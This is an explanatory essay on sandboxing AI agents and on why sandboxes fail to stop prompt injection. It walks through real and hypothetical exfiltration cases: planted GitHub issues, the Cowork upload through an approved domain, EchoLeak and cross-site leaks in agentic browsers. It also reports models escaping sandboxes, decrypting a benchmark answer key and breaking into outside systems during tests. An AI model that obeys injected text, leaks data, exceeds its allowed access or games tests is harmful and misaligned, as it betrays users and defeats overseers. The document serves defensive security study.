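Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command. Its first version ran in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and could access only the files in a folder the user chose to share. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's own password store, and the virtual machine received only a temporary token with limited powers, which Anthropic could revoke separately. Two of the six isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists for this design operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full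 control of the virtual machine.

A link inside a shared folder can point to a file elsewhere on the computer, so the software has to work out where the link leads before it checks whether that location is allowed. Checking first would be the same mistake as a broker accepting `/guest/../secrets`. Cowork can also share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

### Why Anthropic moved the loop

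In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with everything else. Anthropic saw this as a security advantage because no program outside the machine could exempt a command from isolation. Claude Code's loop runs outside its sandbox and determines whether each command is sandboxed, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

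But if the virtual machine failed to start, neither did the loop, and Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Now, when the virtual machine crashes, Claude can still respond and help the user fix the problem.

Anthropic says moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses available to the agent's code. That is a fair description of the commands the agent runs, but the loop itself now has to be trustworthy. If the loop has a bug in the code that handles model output or tool results, the virtual machine no longer contains the damage. Anthropic had also moved local MCP servers out, so the virtual machine doesn't contain those programs either.

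*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes with a similar layout. They send every command from a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) to a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, and the others use Apple's containers and the QEMU virtual machine.

| Product | Loop | Commands | Local MCP servers | Credentials |
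|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | On Anthropic's servers | In a gVisor container | None | No access to the user's computer |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Outside | In an operating-system sandbox | Outside | Commands can read credential files unless the user blocks them |
| Cowork, first version | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | Outside, apart from a temporary token |
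| Cowork, later version | Outside | In the virtual machine | Outside | Outside, apart from a temporary token |
| Codex on a laptop | Outside | In an operating-system sandbox | Outside, with separate controls | Commands may be able to read keys stored in files |

### Codex's defaults and NVIDIA's advice

Codex turns its sandbox on by default, whereas Claude Code's users or administrators have to enable theirs. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, describes the standard settings for a project folder. Commands can write inside the folder and read most files on the computer, but they cannot connect to the network. Codex also blocks changes to a few subfolders, including those that hold its own settings and the settings of Git, the version-control system.

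OpenAI allows broad reading because compilers and other programming tools need files from all over the machine. It accepts that commands may also read files containing passwords or keys. With the network off, commands can't upload those files directly, but they also can't download missing software packages, so developers have a regular reason to relax the restriction.

OpenAI decided against a virtual machine or container for similar reasons. Developers customize their laptops over time, and rebuilding that setup elsewhere takes work. But OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computing environments such as virtual machines for companies that build their own agent services, with separate ones for users who must not share data.

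The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets needed to install software. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with the network off by default. A key needed only for installation is therefore gone before the model reads anything that might manipulate it.

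NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's team for attacking its own AI systems, separates mandatory controls from recommended ones. Codex's defaults come close to the mandatory list and fall short of the recommended one:

| Control | Codex on a laptop | NVIDIA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Off | Mandatory: only known, approved destinations |
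| Writing outside the workspace | Needs approval | Mandatory: blocked, with some files off limits even if the user approves |
| Changing configuration files | Blocked for Codex's and Git's main settings | Mandatory: blocked for all agent settings, with no option to approve |
| Reading outside the workspace | Mostly allowed | Recommended: blocked unless needed |
| What the sandbox covers | Commands | Recommended: the whole code editor and everything it starts |
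| Kernel | Shared with the laptop | Recommended: separate, through virtualisation |
| Approvals | Users can save rules for future commands | Recommended: a new approval every time |

NVIDIA is strict about configuration files because of how coding agents use them. A settings file can define a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain moment, such as when the user submits a prompt. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can write one from inside the sandbox can have a command run outside it later.

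Protecting settings files doesn't close every route of this kind. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a program that tidies code. Many projects keep a copy of it in the workspace, where an agent may change it. If the agent adds malicious code to that copy and the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the code will run with the user's full authority the next time the user saves a file. The change might not appear in Git's list of modified files, because developers often set Git to ignore the folder that contains Prettier.

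NVIDIA also objects to saved approvals. A user might have a good reason to let an agent edit a shell start-up file once, but if the software saves that approval, an attacker can use it later. This advice conflicts with the aim of reducing prompts, so NVIDIA tries to keep prompts rare enough for people to read by allowing routine work inside the workspace without approval.

### Code that ran before consent

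A sandbox protects a user only from code that starts after the sandbox does. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change. The project's Claude Code settings file contains an attacker's hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code normally shows the prompt "Do you trust this folder?", but it read the project's settings during startup and ran the attacker's command before the developer could answer no.

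The attack didn't manipulate the model, and a more cautious model would not have stopped it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the tool wait for the user to accept the prompt before reading or running anything in the project's settings. The company recommends treating a newly opened project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

### Monitoring that stops at the boundary

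Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies use endpoint detection software to watch the programs running on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software couldn't inspect the virtual machine and detected only a single hypervisor process, whatever the agent was doing inside.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. A security team could learn from the logs that an agent had deleted a folder, but too late to stop it. An operating-system sandbox interferes less with live monitoring, because the commands still run as ordinary processes on the computer. Companies that also want a record of what the agent was trying to do can have Codex export its prompts, approval decisions and tool results, but OpenAI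 leaves this export off by default.

### A guest that looks for another route

A programmer fixes a conventional program's behaviour when writing it. If a sandbox stops an image decoder from opening a second file, the decoder gets an error and does whatever its author planned for that case. Malware may contain many ways around a restriction, but its author had to think of each one in advance.

When an action fails, an agent reads the error and chooses what to try next. If it can't download a package, it may search the disk for another copy, try a different address, write a replacement or ask to leave the sandbox. Users generally want this persistence, but the agent may also treat a security restriction as just another obstacle to the task.

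Anthropic has seen this in its own models. Claude has escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark it was taking so that it could decrypt the answer key. No attacker was involved. Anthropic notes that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes than weaker ones but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

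A human attacker who takes over a sandboxed program can also improvise, but an agent improvises in normal use, and a company may run the same agent thousands of times. A gap in the policy that conventional software would never run into is therefore much more likely to matter.

This is also why lists of forbidden commands offer little protection. If the loop refuses to run `curl`, a common download program, but allows Python, the agent can write a short Python script that downloads the same file. NVIDIA points out that the loop can check a command before starting it but has no control over what the program then does. The operating system can apply the same network rule to `curl`, Python and any program they start.

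The established isolation tools have held up fairly well. Anthropic describes the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor in its products as dependable, and says the component that failed was its own network proxy, which let files leave through an approved domain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a search of transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used Anthropic's sandbox tools, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside systems. It found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

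### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had got around their isolation through a shared internal service and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet.

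Both companies had set their models hacking tasks and removed some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents don't indicate how often a released product would behave this way. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack the infrastructure around it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate of such attacks could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The incidents show how much a sandbox depends on its settings and the services around it.

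A sandbox with no internet connection may still need a service that supplies software packages. If that service can connect to the internet, it becomes part of the boundary, and its bugs matter as much as the sandbox's own. GitLab, which runs coding agents for software teams, similarly warns that an agent that takes over a service on an approved list can use that service's connections. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop a single compromised service from opening a path by itself to the internet or to other internal networks.

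Anthropic's incidents didn't require a flaw in any isolation mechanism. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to keep the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than that there is no internet, since that may turn out to be false.

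Ordinary products can have the same kind of configuration problem. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. GitLab's agent platform, which uses the sandbox software that Anthropic released, also runs tasks without the sandbox if the job lacks the necessary privileges, and records a warning in the log. The task can finish normally, so a team that doesn't read the log may never notice. Both products now have a setting that prevents them from running without the sandbox. On macOS, Codex already blocks a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy.

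## Does a sandbox protect anyone when the agent inside is manipulated through its inputs?

The models in the July 2026 incidents got out through misconfigured environments and forgotten services. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need such a gap, because the agent already holds the permissions the attacker wants. A sandbox still protects the machine, its other users and everything outside the agent's permissions. It gives much less protection to the person or company whose data the agent handles.

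### A public issue and a private file

Suppose a company keeps its website code in a public repository and its billing code in a private one. Anyone can report a bug in the website by opening an issue in the public repository. A coding agent reads each new issue, searches both repositories for the cause and posts a comment with its findings. It needs access to the private repository because many of the website's bugs start in the billing code.

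The company's engineers have set up the sandbox with care:

- The agent runs in a fresh container and can read both repositories but change neither.
- It can contact only the code-hosting service and the model's provider.
- A broker outside the container holds the access tokens, so the agent never sees them.
- The agent may post one comment per issue, and the broker scans it for passwords and keys first.

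A stranger opens an issue about a rounding error at checkout. The issue also contains a request that the website doesn't display but the agent receives. The request is for the contents of `discounts.md`, a file in the private repository that lists what each large customer pays. The model follows the request.

| Step | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the issue | It may read public issues | Allowed |
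| The loop sends the issue to the model | It may contact the model's provider | Allowed |
| The agent opens `discounts.md` | It may read the private repository | Allowed |
| The agent copies the file into a draft comment | It may write inside its container | Allowed |
| The agent submits the comment to the broker | It may post one comment per issue | Allowed |
| The broker scans the comment | It must contain no passwords or keys | Allowed, because prices are neither |
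| The broker posts the comment | It may contact the code-hosting service | Allowed |

The stranger then reads the discounts on a public page. No program has escaped the sandbox, stolen a token or contacted an unknown server. Moving the agent into a virtual machine would not block any of these steps.

Researchers have carried out this kind of attack on GitHub, the code-hosting service, at least twice. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user asks Claude to look at the open issues in a public repository. Claude follows instructions planted in one of the issues, reads the user's private repositories, and publishes the user's salary and their plan to move to South America in a public pull request (a proposed code change). Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs found no bug in GitHub's MCP server and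 concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem with a server patch.

GitHub's later system, Agentic Workflows, has much stronger isolation. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in a container behind a firewall, cannot access secrets, and can only propose changes, which a later stage checks before applying them. The engineers assumed that an agent would try to abuse its legitimate channels. Four months after that description appeared, Levi's *GitLost* reported an attack on a workflow that could read an organisation's other repositories. Levi's issue looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent responded by posting a private repository's README file as a public comment. The attack required no credentials or programming. GitHub had safeguards against such leaks, but they failed after Levi reworded the request. Forkast reports that GitHub later described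 the problem in its documentation but issued no security advisory.

Scanning for secrets doesn't solve this. GitHub (2025) had already begun checking for credentials in its MCP server's tool calls involving public repositories. An access key has a recognisable format, but a price list or README file looks like the text of ordinary comments.

### Authority and purpose

A sandbox rule covers a resource and an operation, such as reading a repository or contacting an address, but not the reason for the operation. If an employee reported that a customer was getting the wrong discount, the agent would open `discounts.md` to investigate, and the request would look exactly like the one in the attack. A sandbox that permits the honest task therefore also permits any attack that needs only the same operations.

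If the agent never needs `discounts.md`, the engineers can withhold the file, and the attack fails at the third step. But they would have to know in advance which files the agent might need to handle a bug report, and an agent is useful partly because nobody has to work that out beforehand.

More precise permissions don't stop a manipulated agent from misusing the access it has. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a coding agent that can affect the outside world only through capabilities, which injected text can't create. Its threat model excludes attacks that move data by combining a permitted read with a permitted write, and injected instructions that make the agent misuse authority it was meant to have. The design also needs an ordinary sandbox, because a permitted command such as a test runner will execute whatever code the repository contains.

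*Silent Egress* (2026) finds the same limit in agents that fetch web pages. When a tool is supposed to make web requests, it is hard to tell whether a particular request serves the user or an injected instruction. Reading the agent's answers doesn't help much, because in 95% of the successful attacks the leak happened in a tool call and the final answer looked harmless.

Checks can also each be reasonable and still fail in combination. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked coding agents in their vendors' own repositories and recovered secrets from Anthropic's. He told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026) that one stage would approve a command because it looked safe, and another would publish the output by default. In the discount example, reading the file and posting a comment are both acceptable. The harm comes from moving text from the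 file to the comment, which no rule in the table covers. A rule about where private text may go could stop this, but that is information-flow control, one of the remedies that have to be added to a sandbox.

The agent in the example is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler when it overwrote the billing file under its own licence.

### Why a model can't use the database's solution

The sandbox can't determine the purpose of a request, so the model would have to identify which instructions come from its user. Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases.

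SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a website builds a query by inserting whatever a visitor types into a search box:

```
visitor types   Dana
query           SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'Dana'

visitor types   x' OR 'a' = 'a
query           SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The second visitor's quotation mark ends the customer's name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every customer's invoices. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by using a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE customer = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database never interprets the name as a command, whatever characters it contains, so it searches for a customer named `x' OR 'a' = 'a` and finds none.

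Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against relying on this comparison. His article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that it leads security staff to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. A language model has nothing like the placeholder in a SQL query. It receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, with no separate mechanism for handling instructions.

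In his example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can make the attack harder by putting markers around the CV and training the model to ignore instructions inside them. But the markers are also tokens, and the model's response to them is learned rather than enforced. Filters for suspicious phrases have a similar weakness, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the instruction.

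David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by replacing file names with capabilities, as Hardy proposed. But David C thinks developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a model. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

The likelihood of a successful attack can fall a long way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded about a quarter of the time. On a different benchmark, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the second result suggests that a casual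 attack is unlikely to succeed. It is less reassuring for an agent that reads a public issue tracker, where a determined attacker can keep opening issues.

### How far a sandbox caps the damage

Someone who favours sandboxes might reply that they are meant to limit what a manipulated program can do, not to prevent the manipulation. They still impose that limit when the program is an agent.

This is right, and the limit can prevent a lot of harm. If the company's agent ran on an engineer's laptop without a sandbox, the stranger could have asked for the engineer's cloud keys and used them to enter other systems. With the sandbox, the stranger gets the price list but no access token, and can't change the code. GitLost also supports the reply, because that leak depended on the workflow's permission to read other repositories. If the agent had only had access to the public repository, it could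 have published only what was already public.

But a sandbox can limit the damage only as far as the program's job allows. A picture converter needs one input file and one output file, so an attacker who takes it over gains almost nothing. An agent that answers a manager's email needs the manager's mailbox. David C suggests estimating the impact of a prompt injection by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With the email agent's tools, an attacker could read years of correspondence and send messages in the manager's name, even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

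Some damage within the cap is also permanent. The company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo a leak of its prices to a competitor.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison gives a simpler test for whether an attacker could steal data through an agent. The danger arises when one agent combines three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
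- exposure to content that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data.

The company's agent has all three: the billing code, the public issues and the public comments. Removing any one would prevent the theft. Without access to the private repository, the agent would have no file to leak. If it answered only employees' issues, the stranger couldn't give it instructions, and if only employees could see its comments, the file wouldn't reach the stranger.

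The third item is the easiest to overlook because an agent can send data out without a tool for sending messages. If it can load an image from a web address, it can put the data in the address, and the server that hosts the image will receive the data. A link works the same way once a user clicks it.

Willison is particularly concerned about MCP because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. One tool might read a company's documents and another might fetch web pages. Each could be reasonable alone, and neither developer would know that a user had installed both. A single email tool can also create the whole combination, since a mailbox contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and the tool can send replies. He doesn't think detection products make the combination safe. Vendors often advertise that these products catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing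 grade in web security.

The test only covers data theft, so an agent that passes it can still be unsafe. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files or change code can do harm without access to private data or a connection to the attacker.

### Credentials sent from Claude Code

In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences sent an employee an email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like a colleague's request for help, and most of the prompt described routine setup work. One step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Because every repeat used the same prompt, the result doesn't show how often phishing would succeed in general.

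Anthropic's model-level defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants. This instruction came from the user, who had pasted it without realising what it did, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instruction would have followed it too.

A limit in the environment doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If the sandbox had either hidden the credentials file or blocked unknown network addresses, Claude could not have uploaded the credentials, however persuasive the prompt was. By default, Claude Code's optional sandbox blocks unknown addresses but doesn't hide the credentials file.

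The rules would have worked here because the attack went beyond what the task needed. Ordinary setup work rarely involves sending a credentials file to a stranger's server, so a sandbox can forbid it without disrupting the work. The company in the discount example has no such easy rule, because its agent needs both the private repository and the public comments.

### Files that left through an approved domain

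Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Claude Cowork's network rules blocked unknown addresses, partly to stop injected instructions from sending data out. A security firm published a way to bypass those rules two days after Anthropic released the product in January 2026.

In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user shares a folder of confidential property documents with Cowork, uploads a document found online that contains hidden instructions, and asks for an analysis of the folder. Claude follows the instructions and sends the attacker a loan estimate that includes financial details and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asks for approval. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor also succeeded against Opus 4.5 in another test. The firm says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier reported the same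 flaw in claude.ai, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

Anthropic wrote of the Cowork leak that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork's virtual machine could contact very few addresses, but one was Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs in order to work. That API also stores files for customers, and the hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's account. Anthropic's proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the approved list.

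Anthropic now treats approval of a domain as permission for everything a program can do there. A company that approves a file-sharing site so its agent can download a manual has also allowed uploads to any account on that site, unless the proxy checks more than the address. Cowork's proxy now also checks the session token, and rejects requests to Anthropic's interface that don't carry the virtual machine's own token.

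Anthropic fixed this leak by making the sandbox more precise, which counts in favour of sandboxing. The fix was possible because no legitimate Cowork task requires a stranger's key. If the user had also connected an email account and allowed Cowork to send messages, the attacker could have used hidden instructions to ask Claude to email the loan estimate, and the new token check would not have applied.

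### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Labs used this to extract company data:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections doesn't catch them.
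2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and places sensitive data in the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, which sends the address out.

The Copilot page's Content Security Policy allowed images only from approved domains. But one approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request, so it passed the data to the attacker's server. As with Cowork, the rule checked the destination but not what a program could do there.

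Copilot was another confused deputy, because an email from outside the company directed it to data inside the company. Ravia calls this central problem a scope violation.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Ravia wrote that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but a shorter page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, mentions that companies can configure Copilot to ignore email from outside. That setting would remove the untrusted content from Willison's list, but Copilot then couldn't summarise a customer's emailed complaint.

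A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, used a planted email to make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its employees' computers might not have seen it.

### Harm that leaves with the agent's work

An attacker may not need to get data out if the agent's normal output can carry something harmful. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrated this on a small web application the firm had written. A public issue with hidden instructions led GitHub's Copilot agent, working behind a firewall, to include a backdoor in an otherwise normal pull request. If a maintainer merges the pull request and deploys the application, the attacker can run commands on its server.

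The backdoor in the agent's code does its damage on a different machine, with the permissions of the application's server. By then, the agent's sandbox may no longer exist. A stricter container can't prevent this unless the agent also stops producing code.

Companies usually rely on review to catch such changes. GitHub's workflows also scan proposed code before applying it, and GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists malicious patches among the scan's targets. A reviewer or scanner can miss the backdoor, so this protection is also probabilistic. The reviewer may also be an agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports an attack in which text in a pull request's description led coding agents to merge malicious code without reviewing it. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

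*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested how common such weaknesses are in automated workflows. It ran eleven kinds of attack in real, temporary GitHub repositories rather than simulating the tool calls, so the platform's sandboxes and permissions applied. The five workflows came from four AI providers, and each provider was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack in the configurations tested.

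Most of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own test projects, and real attacks seem to be much rarer than hidden instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub and found that it mainly came from projects steering their own agents. But in at least one real attack, according to AgentWiki, an attacker put instructions in the title of an issue for Cline, a coding tool, and manipulated the bot that sorted Cline's issues. This led to the theft of the credentials for publishing Cline's software package, and then to the release of a malicious version.

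An agent's output can also expose data openly. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the leaked images came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

### When isolation is enough

Isolation can be enough when the agent has no secrets, no way to send data out, and no output that anyone will rely on without checking it. For example, an engineer might use an agent to test whether a public program still runs on a new version of Linux. The agent can work in a container that holds only the program's public code and has no network connection. If the code contains planted instructions, the agent may waste processor time or report a false result, but the engineer can discard the container and check the result by running the program.

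Each condition covers a different risk. If the agent has no secrets, the attacker has nothing to steal, though an agent with a network connection could still attack other people's servers. If it has secrets but no outbound network access, the data stays inside the sandbox unless the answer carries it out, as an image in the answer did in EchoLeak. Disposable output protects against backdoors and false results.

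Few products meet all three conditions. The cloud version of Codex runs without a network connection by default, but developers usually ask it for code they intend to keep, so somebody still has to review that code.

Stricter isolation also makes agents less useful, as with claude.ai's temporary containers. GitHub faced a similar trade-off when it kept secrets away from its coding agents, which need compilers, scripts and other tools. Installing all of them inside the container would have meant allowing more network addresses, so GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the host machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones.

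The company in the example could protect its discounts by giving the agent only the public repository. The agent would still find mistakes in the website's code. But if a stranger reported a fault that started in the billing code, the agent could trace it only as far as the public code goes, and an engineer would have to investigate the rest.

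## Do the browser's boundaries hold when an AI agent does the browsing?

The agent in the GitHub example could read two repositories and post one comment per issue, but an agent in a user's browser can often reach every site where the user is logged in. Several companies now offer agentic browsers, in which a language model reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites at the user's request. The browser still separates sites from one another with the same-origin policy, and often with separate processes, but these defences restrict the code on web pages, and the agent isn't part of any page.

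### A prescription in a public comment

Suppose a user asks her browser's agent to reorder a medicine from an online pharmacy. She then opens a public GitHub issue about software she maintains and asks the agent to reply that a fix is coming. The stranger who wrote the issue included an instruction for automated assistants to start every reply with the user's latest prescription.

1. The agent reads the pharmacy page. The text goes into its history, the record of instructions, page contents and actions that the model works from.
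2. The agent reads the issue, so the stranger's line is now in the history too.
3. The model follows the line and types the name of the medicine into the comment box.
4. The agent clicks "Comment".

If a script on the GitHub page had tried to read the pharmacy page, the browser would have compared their origins and refused. Instead, the agent reads the pharmacy page and later types on the GitHub page, and the browser allows both, as the user wanted. The information passes between the pages through the agent's history, which the browser doesn't check. Running the pages in separate processes doesn't help, because the contents of both go to the same model.

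The same-origin policy has never stopped people from copying text between sites. It leaves that decision to the person, but when an agent does the copying, there may be no such decision.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). In four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet), the agent could read frames from other origins and type into pages. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did neither, though Edge's agent freely read other open tabs. Claude for Chrome also ran JavaScript inside a frame from another origin when asked.

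In Atlas, the researchers got a page to steal the contents of a frame embedded in it, and a frame to steal the contents of the page around it. The second attack is the more realistic danger, because a malicious advertisement could carry it out, while sites with private data usually refuse to appear in other sites' frames. The injected instructions were deliberately simple, and in one test the user told the agent to do whatever the page said. Atlas complied, while the models in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

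### How often data crosses between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether injected text can make an agent copy private data from one site to another. Its benchmark, SOPBench, has ten kinds of source page that hold private data, such as bank accounts, email and pharmacy records, and five kinds of destination: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most are imitations filled with invented data. The paper tests three open-source systems (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) and two commercial browsers (Comet and Atlas), using six models in total. It counts a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data that the injected text requested, so partial leaks don't count.

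They also tested BrowserOS without an attacker. A destination page contained a source page in an iframe, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied private data out of the frame in every run, with all three models tested. This is less alarming because the user had asked for a summary of everything on the page, and most real banks wouldn't load in such a frame. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no injected text, the researchers saw no leaks, so the pharmacy user would probably have been safe without the line the stranger added.

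With injected text, the leak rate depended heavily on the destination. BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the source page. It leaked data to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten kinds of source page, and in 81% of runs for the other. An attacker who owns a form controls everything on it, and an agent told to fill in the form may treat a request for a card number as just another field. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, BrowserOS leaked in more than 80% of runs for 21 of the 50 combinations of source and destination, and SeeAct did so for 32.

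Those figures are for handwritten instructions. When the researchers used another model to rewrite the text repeatedly and keep the versions that worked best, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked to Reddit in 31% to 73% of runs. BrowserOS wasn't much safer on saved copies of real pages, where handwritten attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time.

The evidence on Comet and Atlas is weaker. The researchers had to operate these browsers by hand, so they ran each combination only three times, and the results ranged from no leaks to three. Two leaks in three runs are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 99%. The total for Atlas is more informative, with leaks in 99 of 150 runs. OpenAI is now shutting Atlas down and moving its browsing into ChatGPT and Codex, according to nekuda's *The Agentic Web Summer*. Newer models have also replaced all six in the study, so current rates may differ.

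Wang and colleagues tested five detectors meant to spot the injected text first, and none kept both missed attacks and false alarms low across all five kinds of destination. WebSentinel missed almost no attacks but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean pages, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the attacks.

### Labelling what the agent has read

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. Wang and colleagues built a system that does this, called SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. It keeps a database of what the agent has read and where each piece came from, which makes it a form of information-flow control. In the pharmacy example, it would work like this:

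| Event | Label that SOPGuard records or checks |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the prescription | The text gets the pharmacy's origin |
| The agent reads the issue | The text gets GitHub's origin |
| The agent drafts a reply naming the medicine | The draft inherits the pharmacy's origin |
| The agent tries to type the draft on GitHub | The origins differ, so SOPGuard stops and asks the user |

The third row is the hardest to get right. An agent summarises, calculates and rewrites, so the text it types may not match anything it has read. SOPGuard has the agent's own model identify which earlier pieces of text it used to produce each new one. If SOPGuard instead gave each new piece the label of every site in the history, even a harmless comment on GitHub would trigger a warning after one visit to the pharmacy. Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with people's, on a scale where 1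 means a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from up to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini made more mistakes.

On SOPBench, SOPGuard cut the leak rate to 0.00, with and without an attacker. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, but they took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Labelling also requires extra model calls, which cost money.

SOPGuard relies on the model for labels, so an attacker can also try to manipulate the labelling. The stranger's line could also get the model to report that its reply used only the GitHub page. When Wang and colleagues tried this, handwritten attacks hardly raised the leak rate. Automatically improved ones raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. The attacker has to manipulate the model twice, and if the text is already in the database, SOPGuard looks up its label without using the model. The result of 0.00 comes from attacks that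 weren't designed to defeat SOPGuard.

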